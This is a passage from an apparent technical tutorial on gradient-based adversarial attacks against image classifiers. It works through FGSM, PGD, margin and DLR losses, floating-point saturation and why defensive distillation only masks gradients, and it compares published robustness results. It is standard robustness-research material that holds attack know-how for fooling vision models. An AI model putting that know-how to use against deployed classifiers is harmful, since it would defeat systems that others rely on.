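Coordinates with larger gradient entries contribute more to the predicted rise in loss under FGSM. In the example, the first entry of g is less than a seventh of the second, but FGSM changes both coordinates by 0.1, so the first accounts for only 0.0065 of the predicted rise of 0.055. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) tested how well an attack works when it uses the correct sign for the 30% of coordinates with the largest absolute gradient and random signs for the others. Under generous l2 budgets, this made networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and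 ImageNet misclassify about 70% of the images they had originally classified correctly.

FGSM has the largest linear gain of any single step allowed by an l-infinity budget, even though taking signs turns the step away from g, by about 37 degrees in the example. A raw gradient step, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, has a predicted gain of 0.050 in the example, compared with 0.055 for FGSM, because it leaves most of the first coordinate's allowance unused. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) treats the angle as a source of inefficiency, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, reports similar criticism from other researchers, but the criticism doesn't apply to this single-step case.

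The sign step's angle to the gradient g makes it less effective when the budget is Euclidean. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) compared the two directions at equal l2 length in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. The step along g reduced accuracy significantly more than the sign step. Raw gradients can also help when the attacker computes g on one model and attacks another. Cheng and colleagues report that their replacement for the sign function improved untargeted attacks of this kind by 9.5% on average. A plausible reason is that the best step for the first model need not be the best for the second.

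### Why the true rise exceeds the estimate

The FGSM step in the example moves x to (1.1, 0.9). The logits become 2.0, 1.3 and −0.2, and the loss rises from 0.408 to 0.475. This rise of 0.067 is about a fifth larger than the linear estimate. The other two steps in the table also raise the loss by more than their estimates. In a softmax model with linear logits, the change in loss is never less than the linear estimate.

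To see why, write w_k for the weight vector of class k. A perturbation δ changes logit k by w_k·δ, and the change in the loss is exactly

L(x + δ) − L(x) = log(p_1 exp(w_1·δ) + … + p_K exp(w_K·δ)) − w_y·δ

The expression inside the logarithm is an average, weighted by the original probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Therefore

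L(x + δ) − L(x) ≥ (p_1 w_1·δ + … + p_K w_K·δ) − w_y·δ = g·δ

In the example, the three logits change by 0, 0.3 and −0.2. The weighted average of these changes is 0.055, while the logarithm of the weighted average of their exponentials is 0.067. In geometric terms, cross-entropy is a convex function of x when the logits are linear, so its graph never falls below a tangent plane. For FGSM this gives a guarantee at every budget:

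L(x + ε sign(g)) ≥ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

Dou, Osher and Wang (2018) use the same inequality in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* to prove that FGSM never lowers the loss of a linear softmax model. This does not guarantee that the predicted class changes, and in the example it is still class 1 after the step.

A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for a chosen class. Because the loss is convex, the first-order estimate is still a lower bound on the new loss, so the loss can fall by no more than predicted. With class 3 as the target, the predicted fall for a sign step of 0.1 is 0.255, and the actual fall is 0.244. With three or more classes, a long enough step can pass the lowest point and raise the target loss again. Dou and colleagues therefore need an upper limit on ε for their targeted theorem, even when the logits are linear.

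In a deep network the logits are not linear in x, so the loss need not be convex and the guarantee fails. For example, suppose that an input has one coordinate, the true class has a constant logit of 0 and its only competitor has the logit

z = x − 3 max(0, x − 0.05)

At x = 0 the gradient of the loss is 0.5, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to x = 0.1, and the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.05. But the unit inside the maximum switches on at x = 0.05, and the competitor's logit falls beyond that point. At x = 0.1 that logit is −0.05, and the loss is 0.025 lower than at x = 0.

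For ReLU networks, Dou and colleagues prove that FGSM doesn't lower the loss as long as the step is too small to switch any unit on or off. With one hidden layer, a sufficient condition is

ε < (smallest absolute input to a hidden unit) / (largest l1 norm of a hidden unit's weights)

One hidden unit near its switching point is enough to make this limit tiny. The explicit limit for deeper networks is less reliable because it doesn't account for how earlier layers can enlarge the perturbation before it reaches later ones.

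### Two classes and more than two

With two classes and linear logits, FGSM is the exact worst case within an l-infinity budget. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, so raising the loss and lowering the margin are the same task. Because the margin is linear in x, the linearised problem is the original problem. The lowest margin within the budget is m − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁, and the largest loss is

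log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁))

In a two-class linear softmax model, FGSM finds the perturbation that raises the loss most when each input coordinate can change by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues state this result for logistic regression, which is equivalent to this model. An input of class y can be misclassified as the other class k within the budget only if its margin is no larger than ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁, so one FGSM step is enough to check whether a given input can be misclassified.

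With more classes, each competitor has its own best step, ε sign(w_k − w_y), and these steps can conflict. In the three-class example, class 2 gains most when the first coordinate rises, and class 3 gains most when it falls. FGSM raises the first coordinate, so class 3's gap behind the true class grows from 2 to 2.2. Goodfellow and colleagues use such conflicts to criticise l1 weight decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights during training. It treats every class's weights as if an attacker could exploit them independently, but a single perturbation usually can't align with all of them.

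The gradient resolves this conflict by weighting the competitors by their current probabilities, which can favour the wrong one. Consider a one-dimensional input at x = 0 with logits 2 for the true class, 1 + x for class 2 and −2.5x for class 3. Classes 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.245 and 0.090, as before, so g is 0.245 − 2.5 × 0.090, or about 0.02, and FGSM moves to the right. With a budget of 0.9, this raises the class 2 logit to 1.9 and the loss to 0.65, but the prediction remains correct. Moving 0.9 to the left would have raised the class 3 logit to 2.25 and the loss to 0.89, and changed the predicted label.

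An attacker can avoid this mistake by trying each competitor separately. For a linear softmax model with K classes, this means computing the best step within the budget against each of the K − 1 competitors. If none of these steps causes an error, no perturbation within the budget does. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to deep networks. They linearise the output probabilities, compute the smallest perturbation that should make each competitor overtake the true class, and use the smallest of these. On MNIST, their method was consistently but only slightly more effective than a step along the loss gradient, and computing the gradients requires about K times as much computation.

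In a ReLU network, the K − 1 calculations apply only to the region around x where no unit switches on or off. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows that the smallest l2 perturbation within one such region can be found by solving K − 1 convex problems with standard software. Finding the smallest perturbation overall would require solving these problems for every region. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

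### The tests of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on linear models and on deep networks with maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions of their input.

| Model | Task | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST, ten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
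| Maxout network | MNIST, ten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered digits and 99% on the digits perturbed with FGSM. Because FGSM is exact for this model, 99% is the highest error rate that any perturbation within the same l-infinity budget could cause. FGSM is not exact for the shallow softmax model, but it still fooled that model on nearly every digit.

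Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled the CIFAR-10 images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their budget is not directly comparable with the 8/255 used in later work. They also used an ε of 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale, to change GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple one-step attack, as support for its linear explanation. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because FGSM can also succeed on a curved loss if the loss at the end of the step is high enough. None of the models tested had any defence against the attack, so the error rates are an early baseline and don't show how well FGSM works on later, more robust networks.

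### Repeating the step

The gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the l-infinity version as

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sign(g(x_t)))

Here α is the step size, g(x_t) is the input gradient at the current point, and Π returns the point to the allowed region. For an l-infinity budget, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Each step solves the linearised problem again with a small budget of α. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

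For two-class logistic regression, the signs of the gradient never change, so PGD starting from x ends at the same point as FGSM, given enough steps. When the loss has several peaks, the result depends on where PGD starts. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient is positive to the right of about −0.024 and negative to the left, so PGD from x = 0 moves right, as FGSM does, and misses the error on the left. A start chosen uniformly between −0.9 and 0.9 has a 49% chance of falling on the left, and small steps from there lead to the error. The chance that ten independent starts all miss it is about 1 in 800.

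Mądry and colleagues examined this dependence in deep networks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, since random restarts could easily miss them.

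Signed steps may not be the best choice when an attack takes several steps, because a sequence of individually optimal steps need not be the best sequence. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Seven signed steps reduced the network's accuracy to 43.19%, and seven raw gradient steps reduced it to 44.54%. The signed attack pushed 86.9% of the perturbation's entries to the edge of the budget, compared with 59.1% for the raw attack. Signed steps were also stronger in 15 of 19 further comparisons across models, datasets and budgets.

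They then changed how the raw attack handles clipping. Ordinary PGD clips the perturbation after every step, which discards information about how strongly the gradients pushed each coordinate. Their version keeps an unclipped running total of the raw steps and computes the gradient at a clipped copy. This reduced accuracy to 42.88% in the first test and matched or beat signed PGD in all 19 comparisons, though by less than one percentage point in all but one. Signs are therefore convenient for multi-step attacks but not necessary.

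### One-step and multi-step attacks in evaluation

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, this figure is only an upper bound on true robustness. A one-step attack can leave the bound very loose. In the test by Yang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 65.51% after the first signed step to 43.19% after the seventh. The gap somewhat exaggerates the weakness of one-step attacks, because the attack began at a random point and its step size was tuned for the full run.

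Another approach is to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Foolbox*, a software library for testing models (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), implements FGSM this way. It computes g once, then searches for the smallest ε at which the sign step changes the label. Rauber et al. recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each input, since any single attack may fail.

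Evaluators now rely mainly on multi-step attacks and on combinations of different methods. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble introduced in 2020, combines four attacks, two of which are variants of PGD. FGSM is still useful for quick checks and for generating training examples with little computation. If FGSM succeeds more often than a well-tuned PGD attack with the same budget, evaluators should suspect a faulty PGD attack or uninformative gradients, because PGD can in principle take the FGSM step and continue from there.

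## When cross-entropy misguides an attack

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, try to change the predicted label by raising the cross-entropy loss. This can fail in three ways. The network may still classify the input with the highest loss correctly. The gradient may be extremely small because the network is confident. Rounding errors may also change the gradient's direction.

### A higher loss with the same label

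Consider a network with one input coordinate, x, and six classes. The true class has a constant logit of 0, one competitor has the logit x − 0.5, and each of the other four has the logit −x − 1. The attacker starts at x = 0 and can change x by at most 0.6.

| x | True logit | Single competitor | Each of the other four | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 1.39 | correct |
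| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.12 | correct |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 1.07 | wrong |

At x = 0 the single competitor has a probability of 0.197, and the other four have 0.478 between them. Moving right raises the single competitor's logit and lowers the other four at the same rate, so the gradient is 0.197 − 0.478 = −0.281, and FGSM moves left. The loss reaches 1.39 there because four classes gain probability together, but none of them becomes more likely than the true class. The only adversarial examples lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the single competitor has a higher probability than the true class. Their loss is about 1.07, lower than at the starting point.

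A more thorough search for the highest loss would not help. The logits are linear in x, so the loss is convex, and x = −0.6 is its maximum within the budget. In the earlier one-dimensional example, FGSM moved the wrong way, but the input with the highest loss was misclassified. Random starts help a little in the six-class case. The loss increases with x only above x = 0.443, so PGD from a random point between −0.6 and 0.6 has a 13% chance of ending at a misclassified input. But an attacker who makes several attempts and keeps only the one with the highest loss would discard the successful one.

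*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with two possible outputs of a K-class network whose first class is correct. One output gives the first class a probability of 1/K + s, the second class 1/K − s and every other class 1/K, where s is a small number. The other gives the first class 0.5 − s, the second class 0.5 + s and every other class 0. With ten classes and s = 0.01, the correct prediction has a loss of 2.21 and the wrong one a loss of 0.71. As K grows and s shrinks, the first loss grows without limit while the second stays near log 2. Both this example and the six-class one show that cross-entropy can rank two outputs in the wrong order, but only the six-class example shows that a network can produce such outputs near the same input.

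The problem arises because an attack maximizes a loss that training minimizes. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least log 2, so the loss divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error, which is either 0 or 1. Training limits the error by lowering this bound, but an attack can raise the bound and still leave the error at 0. A loss between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of classes, can occur with either a right or a wrong prediction. With two classes this range is empty, so the problem doesn't arise, but the range widens as K grows. Its upper end is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000.

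### Attacks that use the margin

The simplest remedy is to attack the margin itself. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner popularised this approach in 2016 with an attack that works on the logits. Its untargeted form raises

(highest logit among the competing classes) − z_y

This quantity is minus the margin, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Its gradient is ∇(z_k − z_y), where k is the nearest competitor, and doesn't contain softmax probabilities. In the six-class example, the nearest competitor at x = 0 is the single class, so the gradient is +1 and one step of 0.6 to the right changes the predicted label.

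For a targeted attack on class t, Ozbulak and colleagues write the Carlini-Wagner loss, which the attacker lowers, as

max(highest logit among classes other than t − z_t, −κ)

The constant κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed the highest other score before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the two scores are equal, while a larger κ produces a more confident adversarial example. The full attack adds the squared Euclidean norm of the perturbation to this loss, so it favors a small perturbation rather than the best one within a fixed size limit.

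The margin loss can also direct an attack toward the wrong competitor, because it uses only the highest competing logit. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 + x and −2.5x, class 2 has the highest competing logit at x = 0. The attack therefore moves right, as it does with cross-entropy, and misses the error on the left.

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard introduced in 2016, chooses the competitor by distance instead. At each step it calculates the linearised distance to every competitor's boundary, using the formula given earlier, and moves straight to the nearest one:

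δ = (z_y − z_k) w / ‖w‖₂², with w = ∇(z_k − z_y)

In the original two-coordinate example, class 2's logit is 1 below class 1's, and the difference vector is (1, −2). DeepFool's step is therefore (1, −2)/5 = (0.2, −0.4), which moves x to (1.2, 0.6), where both classes have a logit of 1.8. A slight overshoot then changes the label. In the one-dimensional example where the margin loss fails, the distances are 1 for class 2 and 0.8 for class 3, so DeepFool correctly moves left, toward class 3.

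If the logits are linear, DeepFool's first step is the smallest perturbation that reaches any boundary. In a deep network, the distances to the boundaries are estimates, so DeepFool recalculates them at each new point until the label changes. It can still step toward a boundary that curves away.

The most thorough option is to run a separate attack for each competing class. Robey and colleagues prove that this finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, as long as each attack finds the true maximum of z_k − z_y over all perturbations within the budget. If the maximum is positive for any competing class k, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative for every class, none exists, provided that a tie doesn't count as an error. Unlike the corresponding result for linear models, this holds for any network, but gradient steps can't guarantee the true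 maximum in a deep network.

Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), keeps one perturbation for each competing class. It raises z_k − z_y for each with a standard optimiser, returns the perturbation to the allowed region after every step, and finally selects the class with the greatest lead over the true one. They compared it with PGD on three small networks that they had trained in different ways to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies, in percent, at a budget of 8/255, for the version of each network that did best during training:

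| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.74 | 45.91 | 43.64 |
| TRADES | 47.85 | 47.76 | 44.31 |
| MART | 49.08 | 48.41 | 44.81 |

BETA used more computation, because ten steps for each of nine competitors make 90 gradients per image. But giving PGD four times as many steps reduced accuracy by less than one point, so computation alone probably doesn't explain BETA's lead of three to four points over ten-step PGD. The advantage was less consistent on the networks from the end of training, where BETA was stronger than ten-step PGD for TRADES but slightly weaker for the other two.

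Robey and colleagues also tested BETA on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models. With 30 steps, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. AutoAttack's own targeted component, running for the same 30 steps, did as well as BETA or slightly better on every model. The result therefore supports attacking each class separately more than it supports BETA's objective. The number of gradients needed grows with the number of classes, so 30 steps take 270 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly 30,000 on ImageNet, unless the attacker restricts the search to the most likely competing classes.

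### Small gradients at high confidence

The overall factor 1 − p_y in the input gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. With two classes and a margin m, it is 1/(1 + exp(m)):

| Margin | 1 − p_y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.0000000021 |

This shrinkage is called saturation. Each extra unit of margin divides the gradient by about 2.7, even if the input is no further from the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times as large but leaves every predicted class unchanged.

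The effect of saturation on an attack depends on how the attack sets its step size. An attack that adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient barely moves from a confident starting point. FGSM, signed PGD and normalised l2 steps are unaffected in exact arithmetic, but even they can have difficulty if they use the loss to measure progress, because at a margin of 20 the loss is about two billionths and the differences in loss between candidate points are smaller still.

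In a targeted attack, the gradient instead shrinks after the attack has succeeded, because its factor, 1 − p_t, approaches zero as the target's probability p_t approaches 1. In experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, the target's logit stopped rising under cross-entropy but continued to rise under losses that use the logits directly. This matters if the attacker wants the altered image to survive blurring or to fool another network, since a small margin for the target may not be enough.

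### How rounding changes the direction

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. The next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so if a computer adds anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴ to 1, the result rounds back to 1. To avoid very large exponentials, software normally subtracts the highest logit before computing the softmax. For a correctly classified input with two classes, the denominator is then 1 + exp(−m). It rounds to exactly 1 once exp(−m) falls below 2⁻²⁴, which happens at a margin of

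m = 24 log 2 ≈ 16.6

Beyond this margin, the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the computed loss is exactly 0. The competitor's probability does not disappear at the same point. Floating-point numbers can represent very small values accurately on their own, and they lose them only when adding them to something much larger. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculate when the exponential itself becomes zero, which programmers call underflow. The table sets these limits beside the margins at which p_y rounds to 1:

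| Number format | Margin at which p_y rounds to 1 | Margin at which the competitor's exponential becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

Between the two limits, the residual is wrong in a way that affects its direction. Its entry for the true class, p_y − 1, is zero, while the entries for the competitors remain positive. The computed gradient is therefore

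sum over k ≠ y of p_k ∇z_k

instead of the correct sum of p_k ∇(z_k − z_y). The attack still raises the competitors' logits, but it ignores the effect of each step on the true class.

Suppose the original two-coordinate model has an extra bias of 17 for class 1, so that the logits at x = (1, 1) are 19, 1 and 0. The exact gradient is (0.40, −3.05) × 10⁻⁸, which points in the same direction as without the bias. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true-class term rounds to zero, and the computed gradient is (2.49, −0.96) × 10⁻⁸. This is 61 degrees from the correct direction, although both signs happen to be right.

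Rounding can also change the gradient's signs. Adding the vector (5, 7) to all three weight vectors leaves the exact gradient unchanged, as before, because the residual's entries sum to zero. After rounding they no longer do, and the computed gradient becomes (12.9, 13.6) × 10⁻⁸. FGSM with ε = 0.1 then moves the input by (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.1, −0.1). The margin grows by 0.1 instead of shrinking by 0.3, and the network becomes more confident in the correct answer.

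Ozbulak and colleagues say that 32-bit gradients round to zero below about 10⁻⁸, but that is the precision of numbers near 1. A gradient entry of 10⁻³⁰ can still have the correct sign if the software computes it without subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Since 1 − p_y equals the sum of the competing probabilities, the software can compute the true-class entry as minus that sum. This restores the correct direction until the exponentials round to zero.

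### Temperature and defensive distillation

Dividing all logits by a positive number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax leaves the predicted class unchanged. The loss and its gradient do change. The input gradient becomes

g_T = (1/T) (1 − p_y(T)) × sum over k ≠ y of q_k(T) ∇(z_k − z_y)

where p_y(T) and q_k(T) are the earlier probabilities and weights, calculated from the divided logits. Temperature affects the size of the gradient through the first two factors. For two classes with a margin of 18, the product of these factors is 0.000000015 at T = 1 and 0.015 at T = 14, a millionfold increase. A much higher temperature would shrink the gradient again, because 1 − p_y(T) can't exceed one half in this case while 1/T continues to fall.

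Temperature also affects the direction, since the ratio of two competitors' weights is exp((z_j − z_k)/T). All competitors have almost equal weight at a high temperature, but as the temperature falls, the competitor with the highest logit gets nearly all the weight and the direction approaches that of the margin loss. Roth and colleagues describe the corresponding limit for targeted attacks, in which the residual reduces to a "label flip" that raises the target's logit and lowers the currently predicted class's logit.

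The two effects can require opposite changes to the temperature T. In the six-class example, the gradient points the right way only if T is below 0.36, because the four distant competitors otherwise outweigh the single near one. A saturated network, however, needs a temperature above 1 to make its gradient usable. If it also has many competitors, a temperature high enough to prevent rounding errors can give too much weight to classes that the attack has little chance of reaching.

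Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, shows how temperature can make a network look robust. The defender first trains a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100, and records its class probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and deploys it with the temperature set back to 1.

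During training, only the logits divided by T affect the loss, so the network has to produce logits roughly T times as large as usual to make confident predictions. If the divided logits differ by 5 at T = 100, the deployed network has a margin of 500. In 32-bit arithmetic, the other classes' probabilities are then exactly zero and p_y is exactly 1. Every entry of the residual is therefore zero, so FGSM computes a gradient of zero and leaves the image unchanged.

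The deployed network gives every image the same label at T = 1 as it would at T = 100, so returning the temperature to 1 can't move any decision boundary or remove any adversarial example. It only removes the gradient that an attacker would use to find one. An attacker can get a useful gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss, and the margin loss works without adjustment. Soon after the defence was published, Carlini and Wagner defeated it by attacking the logits. The targeted attack did better in Katzir and Elovici's two-digit experiment because the targeted residual still has entries of 1 and −1 when the target's probability is zero.

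Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attacker little help in finding adversarial examples that exist nearby. Large logits are one cause of masking. Training on single-step attacks can also produce it by making the loss strongly curved, which dividing the logits by a constant doesn't undo. Defences that deliberately shrink the input gradient also need to be checked for masking, since a smaller gradient may reflect either a more stable prediction or only a larger margin.

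### Losses that cancel the scale of the logits

An evaluator usually doesn't know the right temperature in advance, and it differs between images. Several losses therefore adjust to the logits automatically. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) together with AutoAttack in 2020:

DLR = −(z_y − highest competing logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

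The numerator and denominator are both differences between logits, so multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. If class 1 is the true class, the DLR is −1/2 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and also for logits of 200, 100 and 0. An untargeted attack raises the DLR, and a positive value means the prediction is wrong.

Because of its denominator, the DLR lowers the third-highest logit while raising the second-highest, whereas cross-entropy raises both. In this example, the gradient with respect to the three logits is (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25) for the DLR and (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) for cross-entropy. Lowering the third logit can waste part of the step or move the input away from a class that would have been easier to reach. It does no harm in the six-class example, where the DLR step moves right.

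Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu took another approach in 2023 with a loss called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap Δ between the two highest:

MIFPE = cross-entropy of z/Δ

Dividing the logits by Δ, the gap between the two highest, makes those two differ by exactly 1, so an input with an original margin of 500 produces no more saturation than one with a margin of 1. This is equivalent to using a temperature of Δ, recomputed for each image at each step. The software treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

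The rescaled gap of 1 was chosen empirically. Yu and colleagues replace it with a calculated value t* and call the new loss T-MIFPE, with T for "theoretical". They multiply the logits by c = t/Δ and look for the t that makes the gradient least sensitive to rounding. For a correctly classified input, they take the gradient's component along ∇(z_k − z_y), where k is the nearest competitor. Its coefficient is c(1 − p_y), with p_y computed from the rescaled logits. If the absolute rounding error has a fixed bound, the relative error is smallest when this coefficient is largest.

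To find the maximum, write a_j = z_y − z_j for the gap between the true class and competitor j, and define two sums over the competitors:

B = 1 + sum of exp(−c a_j)

A = sum of a_j exp(−c a_j)

The probability of the true class is 1/B, so the coefficient is c(1 − 1/B). Its derivative with respect to c is

1 − 1/B − cA/B²

Setting this to zero gives c = B(B − 1)/A, and multiplying by Δ gives

t* = Δ B(B − 1)/A

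This looks like a formula for t*, but it is an implicit equation, because A and B also depend on t*. With two classes it simplifies to

t* = 1 + exp(−t*)

Substituting 1 on the right gives 1.37, and repeating the substitution gives 1.25, 1.29 and then 1.28, which is the solution to two decimal places. With more classes, the answer depends on all the gaps, and there can be several solutions because A and B are sums of exponentials. For example, one competitor that is 0.01 behind and 1,000 others that are 10 behind produce three solutions, and a program would have to check which one gives the largest coefficient. Yu and colleagues instead treat the condition for the maximum as linear in t, which would guarantee a single solution.

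Based on this calculation, the improvement over MIFPE should be small. With two classes, the coefficient is 0.278/Δ at t = 1.28 and 0.269/Δ at t = 1, a gain of less than 4%. The calculation also assumes a fixed absolute error, which fits the true-class entry, p_y − 1, better than the competitors' small probabilities, because those keep their relative precision.

Once an untargeted attack has changed the label, the relevant coefficient keeps growing with t, so Yu and colleagues choose the largest t for which the true class's exponential doesn't become zero, subject to a minimum of 1. They use a similar rule for targeted attacks that have not yet succeeded. An evaluation that only counts wrong labels doesn't need the adjustment for untargeted attacks, since the attacker can stop at the first error.

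MIFPE and T-MIFPE prevent saturation and rounding errors, but they can't ensure that raising the loss changes the label. In the six-class example, Δ is 0.5 and the attack needs t above log 4, or about 1.39, to move right. MIFPE uses t = 1 and T-MIFPE uses about 1.12, so both move left and fail. Rescaling partly corrects this near a decision boundary, where Δ is small. The rescaled logits are then far apart except for those of the leading classes, so the gradient concentrates on the nearest competitor.

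### Comparing the losses on defended networks

Yu and colleagues compared these losses using the same untargeted PGD attack, with 100 steps, momentum and a gradually decreasing step size. Most of the networks had some form of robust training. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of the fifteen CIFAR-10 models tested with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

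| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.25 | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.10 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.34 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
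| MMA training | 83.28 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

The defence "Neural level sets" is the extreme case. Under cross-entropy it appears to lose only about two points of accuracy, which would make it the most robust model in the comparison. Under T-MIFPE its accuracy falls to 40.12%, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. MIFPE also uses cross-entropy but rescales the logits, so their scale was evidently the main problem. The result does not isolate rounding as the cause, because rescaling also changes the competitors' weights. GAMA-PGD, an attack whose loss compares probabilities instead of logits, left accuracy at 79.69%, which fits the same explanation.

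For most of the other CIFAR-10 models, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy by one to three points more than cross-entropy did. Yu and colleagues also attribute this to floating-point error. That explanation is less convincing for networks with ordinary robust training, because they tend to be much less confident and a 32-bit calculation of p_y is reasonably accurate when margins are well below 17. Close to a decision boundary, rescaling gives extra weight to the nearest competitor, which may account for more of the difference. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing this.

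The margin loss was weaker than cross-entropy on three of the fifteen CIFAR-10 models and on all five MNIST models, though by at most one point. The DLR was weaker than the margin loss on all twenty models. Both losses discard information about the lower-ranked competing classes, which can matter when the attack could reach several of them.

T-MIFPE and MIFPE performed almost identically, as the small theoretical gain would suggest. Their results usually differed by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, and MIFPE was slightly stronger on both ImageNet models. All runs used a single random seed, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are weak evidence that either attack is stronger.

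The results for MMA training show that none of these losses can be assumed sufficient. All five left the network's accuracy above 47%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. AutoAttack runs for at least 4,900 steps and includes a targeted attack, a search for the nearest boundary and a method that doesn't use gradients. The result doesn't show which of these found the additional errors, but changing the loss in a 100-step untargeted attack was not enough to find them all.

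### Cross-entropy on an undefended network

Cross-entropy can work very well against an undefended network. Ozbulak and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted the steps needed to produce the target label. They compared the raw cross-entropy gradient, the sign of that gradient, a "logit loss" that only raises the target's logit, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner margin loss with κ = 20.

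| Attack direction | Average steps with the same multiplier | Average steps with equal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Logit loss | 134 | 80 |
| Margin loss | 126 | 95 |

In the first comparison, Ozbulak and colleagues multiplied every direction by the same constant, so the attacks took steps of very different sizes. The signed attack needed the fewest steps, largely because its steps were bigger. In the second comparison, they rescaled each step to the same size, and the raw cross-entropy gradient needed the fewest steps and reached the target with the smallest total l2 perturbation. Computing 250 steps took between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds for each of the four directions, so the choice of loss barely affected the time per step.

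Cross-entropy has two advantages in this setting. The factor 1 − p_t is close to 1 at the start, so the gradient is not saturated. When several classes compete with the target, cross-entropy also works to lower all of their logits at once, while the margin loss works to lower only the highest. With 1,000 classes, the leading competitor may change many times during the attack. This plausibly explains the margin loss's slower progress, although Ozbulak and colleagues also adjusted the weights of its two logit gradients to reach the lead of 20, which may have affected the result.

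The comparison is less fair to the signed attack. "Equal perturbation" meant an equal l1 norm. For a given l1 norm, a raw gradient step raises a linear loss by more than a sign step does, by a factor of

d‖g‖₂² / ‖g‖₁²

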